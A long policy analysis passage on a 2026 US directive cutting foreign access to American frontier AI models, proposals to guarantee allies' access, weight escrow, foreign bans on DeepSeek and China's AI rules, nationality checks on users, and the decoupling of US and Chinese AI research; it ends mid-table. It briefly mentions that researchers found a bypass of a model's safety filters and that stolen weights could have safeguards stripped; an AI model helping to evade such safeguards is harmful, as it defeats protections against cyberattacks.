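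The summit ended without an agreement on the scheme. In their joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) described the scheme as still under discussion. Less than two weeks later, the United States withdrew the ban from which the partners would have been exempt. In October, Reiners still referred to the scheme only as something the two sides had discussed.

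Lutnick's letter of 26 June set up something similar for companies by letting organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. But he could change the list whenever he wanted, so an ally on it would have had no assurance that its permission would last.

"Trusted partners" also means something different in American policy. In Executive Order 14409 and OpenAI's limited launch in June, trusted partners are the organisations that get a new model before its general release. An ally promised the same access as the American public could therefore still wait weeks longer than a trusted partner for a new model.

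### What the EU got from Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things that AI needs. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), and now has 26. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists Canada's exclusion and the lack of binding commitments among the criticisms of the group, but still considers it a promising forum.

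The EU joined Pax Silica while the June directive was in force, so losing access to two American models had evidently not persuaded European governments to distance themselves from Washington. EU member states gave preliminary agreement at the beginning of June, and Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director-general for digital policy, signed the declaration at the State Department on 23 June. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece signed the same day, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a source of economic security and new opportunities for European business.

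France had objected to joining and called the pact a form of colonisation, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Reiners reports that France dropped its objections after the EU received informal assurances that members would not have to copy American controls on chip exports. The EU could therefore make its own decisions on matters such as sales of ASML's chipmaking machines.

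Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join* reported that member states authorised the Commission to join "without prejudice" to the EU's own rules on export controls and foreign investment screening. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that allies imitate American restrictions, because the EU was negotiating to avoid adopting some of them.

Viola's most important request was for guarantees that the EU could keep buying advanced American chips and using American models, but he returned to Brussels without even an informal promise. The EU could protect its freedom over exports by writing a reservation into its own mandate, but only the United States could promise to keep supplying American models.

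The San Francisco Declaration does not guarantee access. Its signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but do not say who must give access to whom, or what happens if someone withdraws it. They also support joint efforts against economic coercion and supply disruptions. An ally could cite that passage to Washington after another cut-off, but the declaration is not binding and offers no remedy.

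Only ten governments signed, and the EU did not. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported a few days earlier that EU countries objected to the vague definitions and the risk to their freedom to regulate. They also disliked the term "superintelligence", which the American government now uses for AI in general.

In August, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a leaked US State Department letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. The main Chinese initiative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, grew from 29 founding members in July to 37 members by November, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*.

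The warning seems to have had little effect. The Standard notes that Kazakhstan belongs to both groups and Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China days after signing the San Francisco Declaration. If the United States offered guaranteed access, it would probably attach a similar condition. Some allies might then have to give up Chinese partnerships, and perhaps their cheapest fallback, in return for the promise.

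### Reiners and Helberg on the value of a promise

Reiners thinks Washington should guarantee Europe's access to American AI out of self-interest. The United States wants other countries to build on its technology instead of China's, and it needs European help to reduce China's hold on critical minerals. Fear of a cut-off works against both aims by driving Europeans towards their own systems or Chinese open-weight models. Reiners also thinks Washington is unlikely to use a cut-off to coerce its allies, so it would give up little by promising not to.

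Viola came home without a promise of access, which is odd if Washington would give up so little by making one. Reiners's explanation is that Washington wants allies to depend on American technology while keeping the option to use that dependence as leverage. A more innocent explanation is that officials cannot know what the next model will be able to do, so they may not want to promise anyone access to it. Both explanations fit the refusal, but they call for different remedies. A government worried about dangerous models could accept a promise with a narrow exception for emergencies, while one that wanted leverage would resist any promise that effectively guaranteed access.

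Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, argues that countries should not want independence in AI. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he criticises the United Nations for encouraging every country to own a minimum set of computers, data and models. He imagines 40 governments each paying for a national champion to copy the same things, in markets too small to support even one champion. By the time they finished, he argues, American companies would have moved on. He would rather countries specialise, buy the rest from partners they trust, and build up what their own companies learn from using AI.

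His example is 5G. The United States had no national champion to build the radio equipment for mobile networks, so American companies bought it from trusted allies and concentrated on software, cloud services and AI.

Much of what Helberg says about cost is right, and his objection to small national champions agrees with the theory that a barrier helps little if a country has too few users. But he judges national models by whether they make money at the frontier, whereas a government buys fallback capacity as insurance. A British model a year behind the frontier would be a poor product but might still be very useful during a long cut-off.

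The 5G comparison is also weaker than it looks. A mobile operator has the radio equipment on its own towers and could keep using it for some time if the supplier stopped selling, whereas users of a hosted model would lose access as soon as the provider cut them off. The United States also bought from allies that had never cut it off, while Helberg is asking allies to rely on a country that cut them off in June. He does not mention that cut-off or offer any assurance about future ones.

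Helberg's argument for specialisation works only if the countries that specialise keep supplying one another. It is therefore a good reason to offer the guarantee that Reiners wants, because countries that trusted American supply would have less reason to build the copies he considers wasteful.

### What would make a guarantee believable

A simple test for any proposed guarantee is what it would have done on the evening of 12 June, when Anthropic received the directive.

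| Form of guarantee | Who could end or override it | Likely effect in June |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the developer | The US government, by making the service illegal | Perhaps a refund |
| Assurance from the administration | The same administration or the next one | Some embarrassment for Washington |
| Treaty with a security exception | The president, by invoking the exception | Grounds for a formal complaint |
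| Statute limiting the Commerce Department | Congress, or the president under any emergency power left in the law | A delayed or shorter cut-off |

A contract could still protect an ally against commercial trouble, for example by requiring a developer to give six months' notice before withdrawing a model. The American government's signature would also help. But the June letter imposed a new licence requirement by itself, so another letter could override a general statement that British users need no licence. Lasting protection would require a statute limiting the power to send such letters.

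It would need fairly detailed terms:

- **Scope.** It would cover hosted access to any model on general release in the United States, for people and organisations in named countries.
- **Evidence.** Officials would have to describe the danger in writing, show the developer their technical evidence and consult other departments.
- **Duration.** An emergency suspension would end after a fixed time, such as 14 days, unless a more senior body renewed it.
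- **Equal treatment.** The government could not suspend access for users in allied countries unless it also suspended access for Americans.

Any such law would almost certainly let someone, probably the president, suspend access in an emergency, because Congress would not want to force a company to keep running a model that was helping attackers break into a power grid. A guarantee could therefore never rule out a cut-off, and a president determined to use the exception could describe many things as an emergency.

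A time limit might therefore be worth more than a promise never to suspend access. In the earlier worked example, a promise that reduced the yearly chance of a cut-off from 0.2 to 0.15 would leave that chance above the break-even point of 0.125, so the ally should still pay for a fallback. If the law reliably limited each cut-off to 14 days, the ally could do without a fallback, because a cut-off that short would cost less. The United States would also find a time limit easier to accept, because it could still act within hours.

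Equal treatment would be harder for an administration to evade. The June shutdown also hit Americans, so they had their own reasons to press for the models' return. If Anthropic can sort its users by nationality next time, a shutdown might affect only foreigners. An equal-treatment rule would bring back the domestic pressure. Countries under an arms embargo would not be on the list, so the United States could still exclude them.

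Allies can also make a guarantee more credible by agreeing in advance what they will do if the United States breaks it. Japan supplies important chipmaking equipment and South Korea dominates advanced memory chips. Either could make its cooperation on export controls conditional on access to models, so that it would lapse after, say, 30 days without access. Britain and Canada would probably need to act with others to make a similar threat. The EU could have asked for a clause like this before it joined Pax Silica. Membership is not binding, so the EU can still cooperate less, but it gave up the easiest moment to bargain.

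### Keeping a copy on allied soil

An ally could rely less on promises of access if it had a copy of the model's weights in its own territory. No published American rule currently requires a licence for such a copy simply because the model is large. How much the copy would protect the ally depends on who controls it.

If Anthropic ran Claude in its own data centre near London, British users might get faster answers and better data protection, but they would get almost no protection against a cut-off, because the June directive covered foreign persons wherever they were. Anthropic would have to turn off the London servers as well or risk prosecution.

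An escrow arrangement would go further. The company would place an encrypted copy of the weights in a British government facility, and Britain could unlock it if access stopped for more than an agreed period. A British institution would have to hold a key from the start, because it might be a crime under American law for the company to hand one over during a ban. Washington could still forbid the release, but it would have no practical way to stop it. Britain would also need enough chips to run the model, and its planned supercomputer might be more useful for that than for training a rival to Claude.

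The ally could also license a copy and run it all the time, as companies already do with open-weight models. That would be the most secure arrangement for the ally, because it would have tested the system before needing it.

Each step makes the arrangement riskier for the supplier. Spies or criminals could steal the weights from a foreign facility and strip out the safeguards. The company also could not be sure that a foreign government would update its copy with later fixes, such as the classifier that Anthropic added in June. The American government would probably object most strongly to sharing the models that allies most want for cyber defence.

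A copy of an older model might be a workable compromise. The June directive did not restrict Claude Opus 4.8, so American officials apparently thought foreigners could safely keep using it while the newer models were off limits. If each developer put its previous model in escrow whenever it released a new one, the ally would always have a fallback about one generation old, without depending on China to keep publishing weights. The supplier would risk losing only a model that competitors had probably begun to match. The copy would still age during a long cut-off. It would probably be good enough for offices and hospitals, but a team defending a power grid might find even a one-generation gap too large.

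## Barriers against foreign models and a divided internet

A guarantee from Washington would help only people whose governments allow American models and whose provider agrees to serve them. In mainland China, usually neither condition is met. Several other countries bar officials from using Chinese chatbots at work. The June directive cannot have caused most of these barriers, because they existed before it.

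### China's rules for public AI services

The Chinese government has blocked foreign websites for more than two decades, mainly to control what people read, and it treats chatbots in much the same way. Its rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers such a system to the public in mainland China must keep the output in line with "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator can have network operators block foreign services that break the rules.

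To pass the assessment under a February 2024 technical standard, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permissible ones, so a company could not pass with a chatbot that refused everything. A company that built its service on someone else's model also had to choose one that was already registered, which effectively ruled out a public chatbot based on Claude or GPT.

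The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that iPhones sold in China would use his company's AI. Apple uses OpenAI's technology in iPhones elsewhere.

The rules do not cover models that a company or laboratory uses only internally, so a Chinese bank could run an American open-weight model for its own staff. Such models became harder to find in 2023, when China blocked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. Chinese developers turned to domestic sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope, though they still publish their own models on Hugging Face for foreign users.

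China's 2023 rules came ten months after the first big American chip controls, but they had more to do with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They regulate speech, extending a censorship system that already covered search engines and social media. They also gave Chinese developers a home market without their strongest competitors, which officials may have welcomed.

### Bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The company stored users' data on servers in China. Governments and regulators began restricting the app within days.

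| Where | Date | Stated ground | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | 30 January 2025 | Inadequate answers about how the company used personal data | DeepSeek may not process Italian users' data |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Leaks of data across the border | Government bodies and critical infrastructure |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Unacceptable security risk | Federal government systems and devices |
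| South Korea's privacy regulator | 15 February 2025 | Unclear handling and sharing of personal data | New downloads, until late April 2025 |
| Berlin's data protection commissioner | 27 June 2025 | Unlawful transfer of personal data to China | A report asking Apple and Google to consider removing the app in Germany |
| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | Access to data by the Chinese state | Public administration |

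Governments mostly restricted their own staff, and an Australian civil servant could still use DeepSeek on a private phone. Privacy regulators acted on behalf of the whole public. In South Korea, people who already had the app could keep it, and downloads resumed after the company changed its privacy terms. The South Korean restriction was therefore a way to make DeepSeek comply with local law, which it could do while remaining a foreign company.

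All six measures concern data that leave the country, and none depends on what the model can do. They restrict the hosted service much more than the weights. The Czech cybersecurity agency explicitly exempted DeepSeek's open models when an organisation runs them on its own machines without contact with the company. A government could therefore ban a Chinese app for its staff and still rely on a Chinese model as a fallback.

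In a memo of 29 January 2025, India's finance ministry told its staff to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office devices because either could expose confidential documents. This inbound barrier applies equally to an American company and a Chinese one.

The same app, with the same privacy policy, reached all these countries in the same month. That is enough to explain why their restrictions followed one another so quickly, although some officials may also have copied their neighbours.

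### American limits on Chinese models

The United States restricted DeepSeek at about the same time. In January 2025, the Navy warned its members not to use the company's models, and Texas banned the app from state devices on 31 January. Several other states and federal agencies followed. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to remove from its systems AI made by DeepSeek or the hedge fund behind it.

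These rules cover government work and do not stop an American company from downloading Kimi K3 and running it on its own servers. Many American start-ups build on Chinese weights because they are cheap.

The Commerce Department could use a broader power against Chinese AI, under a 2019 executive order that lets it prohibit technology transactions involving a "foreign adversary". In June 2024 it used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. A similar order could shut out a Chinese chatbot fairly easily, but it would do little to stop Americans from using model weights they already have. Likewise, the sanctions that officials threatened against Moonshot in July 2026 would probably hurt its paid API much more than the use of its free models.

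The United States had inbound barriers against Chinese AI well before it imposed the outbound control of June 2026. A Chinese official could have found an American precedent for either kind of restriction.

### Limits that companies set themselves

American developers also decide which countries to serve. OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API requests from there. A person in Shanghai who wants to use ChatGPT faces both China's restrictions and OpenAI's, and would still lack access if only one of them were lifted.

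In September 2025, Anthropic, which already refused customers in China, began refusing any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it does not serve. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore lost access. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that the companies could use its models to train competing ones.

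Nine months before the June directive, that rule had already affected Chinese groups much as an outbound control would, although no government had ordered it. Chinese companies therefore had little official access to Claude left to lose in June.

Companies sometimes withhold models from allies as well. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence excluded people and companies based in the European Union from the versions that could process images. Meta had complained that European regulation was too unpredictable. Europeans could still use finished products that others had built with these models. The EU's rules, or uncertainty about them, led Meta to hold back, and the US government had no part in the decision.

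### How providers sort their users

To apply any of these limits, a provider has to work out who or where its users are. Each of the usual methods checks something slightly different.

| Method | What it shows | Whom it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Roughly where the connection enters the internet | Travellers, and staff whose employer routes traffic through another country |
| Payment card or billing address | Where the bank or the account is | Expatriates; employees behind a company account; free users, who have no card on file |
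| Company ownership | Who controls the customer | Firms with hidden or changing owners |
| Identity document | One nationality of the person who shows it | Dual citizens, and foreigners with permanent residence |

Determined users can get around all of these methods to some degree, so the limits stop ordinary customers more reliably than hostile ones.

A location check works for an embargo on a country but is nearly useless for a rule about nationality. It would have let a French engineer in Boston keep using Fable 5 and blocked an American on holiday in Paris. An ownership rule has a threshold. Under Anthropic's rule, a company that is 49% Chinese-owned passes and one that is 51% Chinese-owned fails, even if the same people run both.

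A passport check cannot establish who is entitled to access. Green-card holders are not "foreign persons" in US export law, so an Indian citizen with a green card would show an Indian passport and still be entitled to access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the June order as covering "any foreign national", which could well include that person, but the letter that Bloomberg obtained used the narrower legal term.

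Document checks would also burden people the government never meant to exclude. Only about half of Americans have a passport, and an ordinary driving licence does not prove citizenship. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 100 million users, each check takes five minutes, and 1% of eligible users are wrongly rejected. Users would spend more than eight million hours on the checks, and up to a million would lose access until someone reviewed their case.

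They would also lose some privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and their marriages, and a check would tie those questions to a legal name. The provider or its contractor would hold many documents that criminals would like to steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers had obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users from an outside contractor. A provider could reduce the risk by deleting each document after the check and keeping only the result, though it might then struggle to prove to the Commerce Department that it had checked properly.

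Some checks of this kind already exist. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued identity document before it lets them use some of its most advanced models through the API. Checking a few thousand developers is much easier than checking everyone who uses AI for everyday tasks.

### Why unequal access matters for software security

Companies and governments in most countries run much of the same software, including free components that volunteers maintain. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division in China found a serious flaw in one of these, Log4j, which a vast number of programs use to keep records. He reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, and the foundation published a fix that anyone in the world could install.

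China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly reported a software flaw to it. Under Chinese rules that took effect that September, makers of software and network equipment must report flaws to the ministry within two days. People who find a flaw may not share unpublished details with foreigners other than the product's maker. States had therefore begun to restrict knowledge of software flaws by nationality before any AI model was good at finding them.

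A model such as Claude Mythos makes that division matter more. If an American company uses it to find a flaw in a shared component, the repair helps everyone, including allies without the model. Those allies are worse off with software that only they use, because an American bank is unlikely to search the code behind Estonia's health records or a Belgian rail operator's signalling system.

Allies without access to the model may also get fixes late, because they have to wait for security patches to be published. Attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, so organisations that are slow to install it are in more danger than before its release. A partner with access to the model can find and fix the flaw in its own systems before then.

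Whoever finds a software flaw may also keep it secret. Before the Ankara summit, Stanciuc reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) that American agencies were testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence. Under a long-standing American procedure, officials weigh whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for intelligence work. If only American agencies can find a flaw, an ally depends on a decision it has no part in.

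How much this matters depends on how far ahead the restricted model is. The German Marshall Fund think-tank paper *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, though not what Mythos 5 does. RUSI adds that governments may focus so much on frontier AI that they neglect basic protections such as secure logins and training against phishing. A ministry with weak passwords would probably gain more from fixing them than from access to Mythos 5.

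### Which allies had Mythos

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the first version, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first outside the United States to test it. According to IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*, Germany and several other European countries had sought access since April, but only a few governments could run tests at first.

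The larger expansion came on 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further partners in more than 15 countries, most of them providers of critical infrastructure, once they had met its security requirements. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of 14 countries that the Financial Times got from one unnamed person. Eight are NATO members: Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The others include Australia, India, Japan and South Korea. Poland, Türkiye and the Baltic states are not on the list, but it is incomplete, since Anthropic counted more than 15 countries. Access for a German electricity company also does not mean that the German government has access.

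The European Union negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic offered it after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, but the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Two weeks later, the directive cut off all foreigners. When the Commerce Department began to relax the directive, a small group of American cybersecurity firms got Mythos 5 back first, Hürriyet Daily News' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* reported.

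ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access, which the directive complicated further. The directive therefore explains only part of the delay. According to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1 but was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. During the delay, the EU could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, according to Axios.

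Britain's access to new models narrowed in the same month. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The British institute wrote in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. So Britain, which had the earliest foreign access to Mythos, had no more access than Brussels when the next version came out.

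The United States withdrew its request in October, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models the institute was now testing, but did not say whether Mythos 5.1 was another. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The United States imposed and lifted the restriction without a published order, which made it easier to reverse and makes it easier to repeat.

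### The NATO summit in Ankara

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the Commerce Department withdrew the directive. By then, anyone in an allied country could use Fable 5 again, so the remaining disagreement was over Mythos.

Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber affairs, had already told Politico that AI was changing the threats NATO faces and that the alliance had to adapt, according to Stanciuc. On 1 July the European Commission's spokesman had said the Commission looked forward to intensifying talks with Anthropic. He added that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", presumably because American officials had been pressing Brussels to loosen its digital rules.

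Trump explained the problem differently, telling Axios that the United States was leading everybody "by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way as a place for entrepreneurs. On that view, Europeans lacked the best models because they had not built them, and an American president had no particular duty to make up for it.

The NATO leaders did not settle the question in public. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, they wrote that they were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models", but did not say whose models these would be or who could withdraw them. Stanciuc had predicted that the argument would be confined to private conversations. Some leaders may have raised it with Trump privately, but the summit produced no commitment on access that an ally could later cite.

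IBTimes UK links the dispute to Europe's efforts to build its own military AI through a partnership between Mistral and the German defence company Helsing. But the two companies agreed to work together in 2025, well before anyone outside Anthropic knew about Mythos. The German Marshall Fund would prefer a permanent transatlantic working group where officials could settle such disputes before one side cuts the other off.

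### The case for limited release

Anthropic restricts Mythos on the grounds that finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. The company's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Someone then has to confirm each one, tell the maintainers, write a repair and get users to install it. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have found the same flaws while most were still unrepaired.

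In June, the company expected many competitors to have equally capable models within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Limited release would therefore give defenders a head start that ends between December 2026 and June 2027. The announcement does not state how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired, so it is hard to judge how well they were using the time.

There was also good reason to doubt that filters alone would be enough. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. The narrow bypass that Amazon's researchers then found in Fable 5's filters gave that claim some support.

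All this supports keeping the group of users small and carefully vetted but, like the case for the June directive, it does not show that the users should be American. Each extra site gives spies another target, so Anthropic was right to ask ENISA for safeguards first. RUSI accepts tiered access on similar grounds, but asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and how those left out can appeal. The American threshold for covered models is classified, while the EU's AI Act states publicly when its AI Office may demand access to a model.

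The repair bottleneck also affects shared and national software differently. Suppose the maintainers of a shared component can repair 50 flaws a week and already know of 1,000. They have 20 weeks of work, and a second country searching the same code would only add to their backlog. An Estonian team that looks after the country's health records has no such backlog because nobody has searched its code, so access to Mythos would help it immediately.

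Britain's experience suggests that governments have plenty of such code. Narayan reported in October that two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in British government systems. Some will be false alarms, but no foreign partner would have looked for the real ones. By Anthropic's shorter estimate, the head start was more than half over when ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September.

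## What separated ecosystems do to AI research

Barriers between countries have already changed who does AI research with whom. Fewer foreign researchers are moving to the United States, and American and Chinese scientists write a smaller share of their papers together. Both trends began well before the June 2026 directive. Many researchers abroad fear most that developers will stop releasing the best open-weight models, but that is still only a prediction.

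When a collaboration ends, the research may be diverted, duplicated or lost, and a count of joint papers does not show which. It is diverted if a Chinese student who would have gone to Stanford goes to Toronto and writes much the same thesis there. It is duplicated if two laboratories that would have shared a result each fund the work separately. It is lost only if nobody does it, or if people do it later or less well.

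### People

American AI research depends heavily on people who trained abroad. The think tank MacroPolo examined where researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI, had studied. Of those working at American institutions, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of those who studied in China have since become US citizens or green-card holders, whom the deemed-export rules do not cover.

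If the Commerce Department put a new model under those rules, the laboratory would have to find out the immigration status of everyone on the project and keep unlicensed staff away from the weights, the code, and the meetings and chat channels where colleagues discuss them. In a team of ten, restricting four unlicensed members (40%) would leave only 15 of the 45 possible pairs of colleagues able to work on the model together, a loss of two-thirds.

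Companies may need to sort users as well as staff by nationality. After the June directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls for checking users' nationality. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it is unclear how much research it delayed. The 18-day interruption probably did little lasting harm, but a permanent rule of the same kind would give foreign researchers a good reason to work elsewhere.

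Many researchers had stopped moving to the United States before the directive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year alone. For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the year before last and 11 in the last year, so about half of the total fall came in a single year. Visa policy is a more likely cause than the directive, which came two months after the report. In September 2025 the United States added a $100,000 fee to many new applications for the H-1B visa, which technology companies use to hire from abroad.

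Economists have estimated how political tension affects scientists, although mostly outside AI. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) uses CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese researchers with others before and after US–China relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American PhD programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay in the United States afterwards. Both groups became more likely to go to another English-speaking country.

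Flynn and colleagues also found that the output of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States fell by 2–6%. Scientists in China cited American work much less than before, but their average output did not fall.

Researchers who had worked most closely with Americans may have fared worse than the average. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, studied the effects of the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that began in 2018. Chinese researchers who had previously written with Americans turned to other co-authors, and the average quality of their publications fell.

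American scientists with Chinese partners were affected too. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began investigating researchers' foreign ties. *The impact of US-China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the investigations began, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with partners in other countries, especially when the comparison took account of each paper's impact. The study covered medical fields, where a laboratory may depend on one public funder. AI researchers can more easily find money in industry, so the effect on them could be smaller.

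### Joint papers

The United States and China have long been each other's main partners in AI research. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) reported that they had written more than 46,000 AI papers together over the previous decade, the most of any two countries. According to Stanford HAI, the yearly total grew fivefold between 2010 and 2021, when it reached 9,660, compared with 3,560 for the United States and Britain.

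The growth then seems to have stopped, though sources disagree about when. South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* (2022) reported that the 2021 figure was down from more than 10,000 the year before. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, found no decline in AI collaboration in its own data around that time, although joint US–China research across all fields fell by 5% in 2021.

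Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer break in a longer series, covering 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They describe 2017–2021 as the peak of collaboration and the years since as "strategic bifurcation". Marina Zhang told The Wire China (2026) that the US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that the research network is separating into two clusters, one around China and one around the United States.

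Part of the fall in the joint share would have happened without any political barrier, because Chinese science has grown so fast. Suppose Chinese researchers write 100,000 AI papers one year and 200,000 five years later, with 10,000 co-written with Americans each time. The joint share has halved although no partnership has ended. According to The Wire China, the Association for Computing Machinery, a New York publisher of computer science, published 40,000 articles last year, and 40% of them had a corresponding author in China, double the figure for 2020. Chinese researchers also now have many more potential partners at home.

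Fear explains some of the rest. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading American public university found it very hard to get applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, China's two most prestigious. He was also wary of contact with Chinese colleagues, although all his research is public. These are individual accounts, but they are consistent with what Flynn and colleagues found about students.

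Researchers who stop writing together can still read each other's papers. An expert quoted by Tech Monitor said that most American research would reach Chinese researchers even without joint projects. Researchers who stop collaborating mainly lose what papers leave out, such as failed experiments, unpublished data and advice on getting someone else's code to run. That loss is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody counts the experiments that talking to a collaborator would have made unnecessary.

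### The NeurIPS dispute

NeurIPS is an annual conference for peer-reviewed AI research. According to KrASIA, it accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, and more of their authors came from Tsinghua than from any other institution, with Google second.

On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS organisers published a handbook for that year's conference with a link to a broad database of organisations under US sanctions. They announced that they would not review or publish papers from institutions subject to sanctions and trade restrictions, which would have excluded Huawei, SenseTime and other Chinese companies. Until then, according to Baptista, NeurIPS had turned away only organisations on the US Treasury's list of "Specially Designated Nationals", which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers.

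American law did not require the wider ban. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* explains that the United States limits business with the listed companies but has no rules about their academic publishing or conference attendance.

Chinese researchers reacted within days. Caixin Global (2026) reported that senior researchers had resigned from the conference and that the China Computer Federation had urged its members to withdraw unless the rule changed. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced a boycott on 27 March, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. CAST also withdrew funding from Chinese scientists who had applied to attend.

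The organisers apologised and reversed the rule the same day. NeurIPS (2026) said a misunderstanding with its lawyers had led it to link to a tool that covered far more organisations than it had to exclude.

CAST has kept its boycott and still refuses to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when it assesses scientists' work. One Chinese scientist who has helped to run the review process told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because doing so might look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. He added that CAST and other national bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

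The link between an American restriction and a Chinese one is much clearer here than with the export controls. CAST acted within days and named the rule it was answering, as a retaliating state would. But it kept its boycott after the rule was gone, which looks more like protection against being excluded again. CAST is a federation closely tied to the state, not a ministry, so its boycott isn't a law and researchers may still attend.

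The boycott probably diverts more papers than it prevents, since a team that avoids NeurIPS can submit the same work to another conference. Chinese researchers remain active abroad. PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions*, an automated news summary, reports that over half of the papers accepted at ICLR, another large AI conference, came from mainland China and Hong Kong. It treats this as a sign that the dispute has not deterred Chinese researchers, but they had submitted those papers the previous September, about six months before the dispute, so the figure cannot show its effect.

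In late November, the NeurIPS handbook's section on institutional eligibility only referred readers to US State Department guidelines. The 2026 conference takes place in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, which helps researchers who cannot get an American visa, but Chinese authors still have to consult those guidelines to learn whether their institution may take part.

### How much research uses Chinese open models

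Chinese open-weight models now have more downloads than American ones, but the size of the lead depends on what each study counts. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and the American ones had 723 million. Hugging Face (2026) found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on its platform over the previous year. The Decoder reported two further studies, one of popular new models and one by Stanford researchers that covered every download.

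| Study | Downloads counted | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
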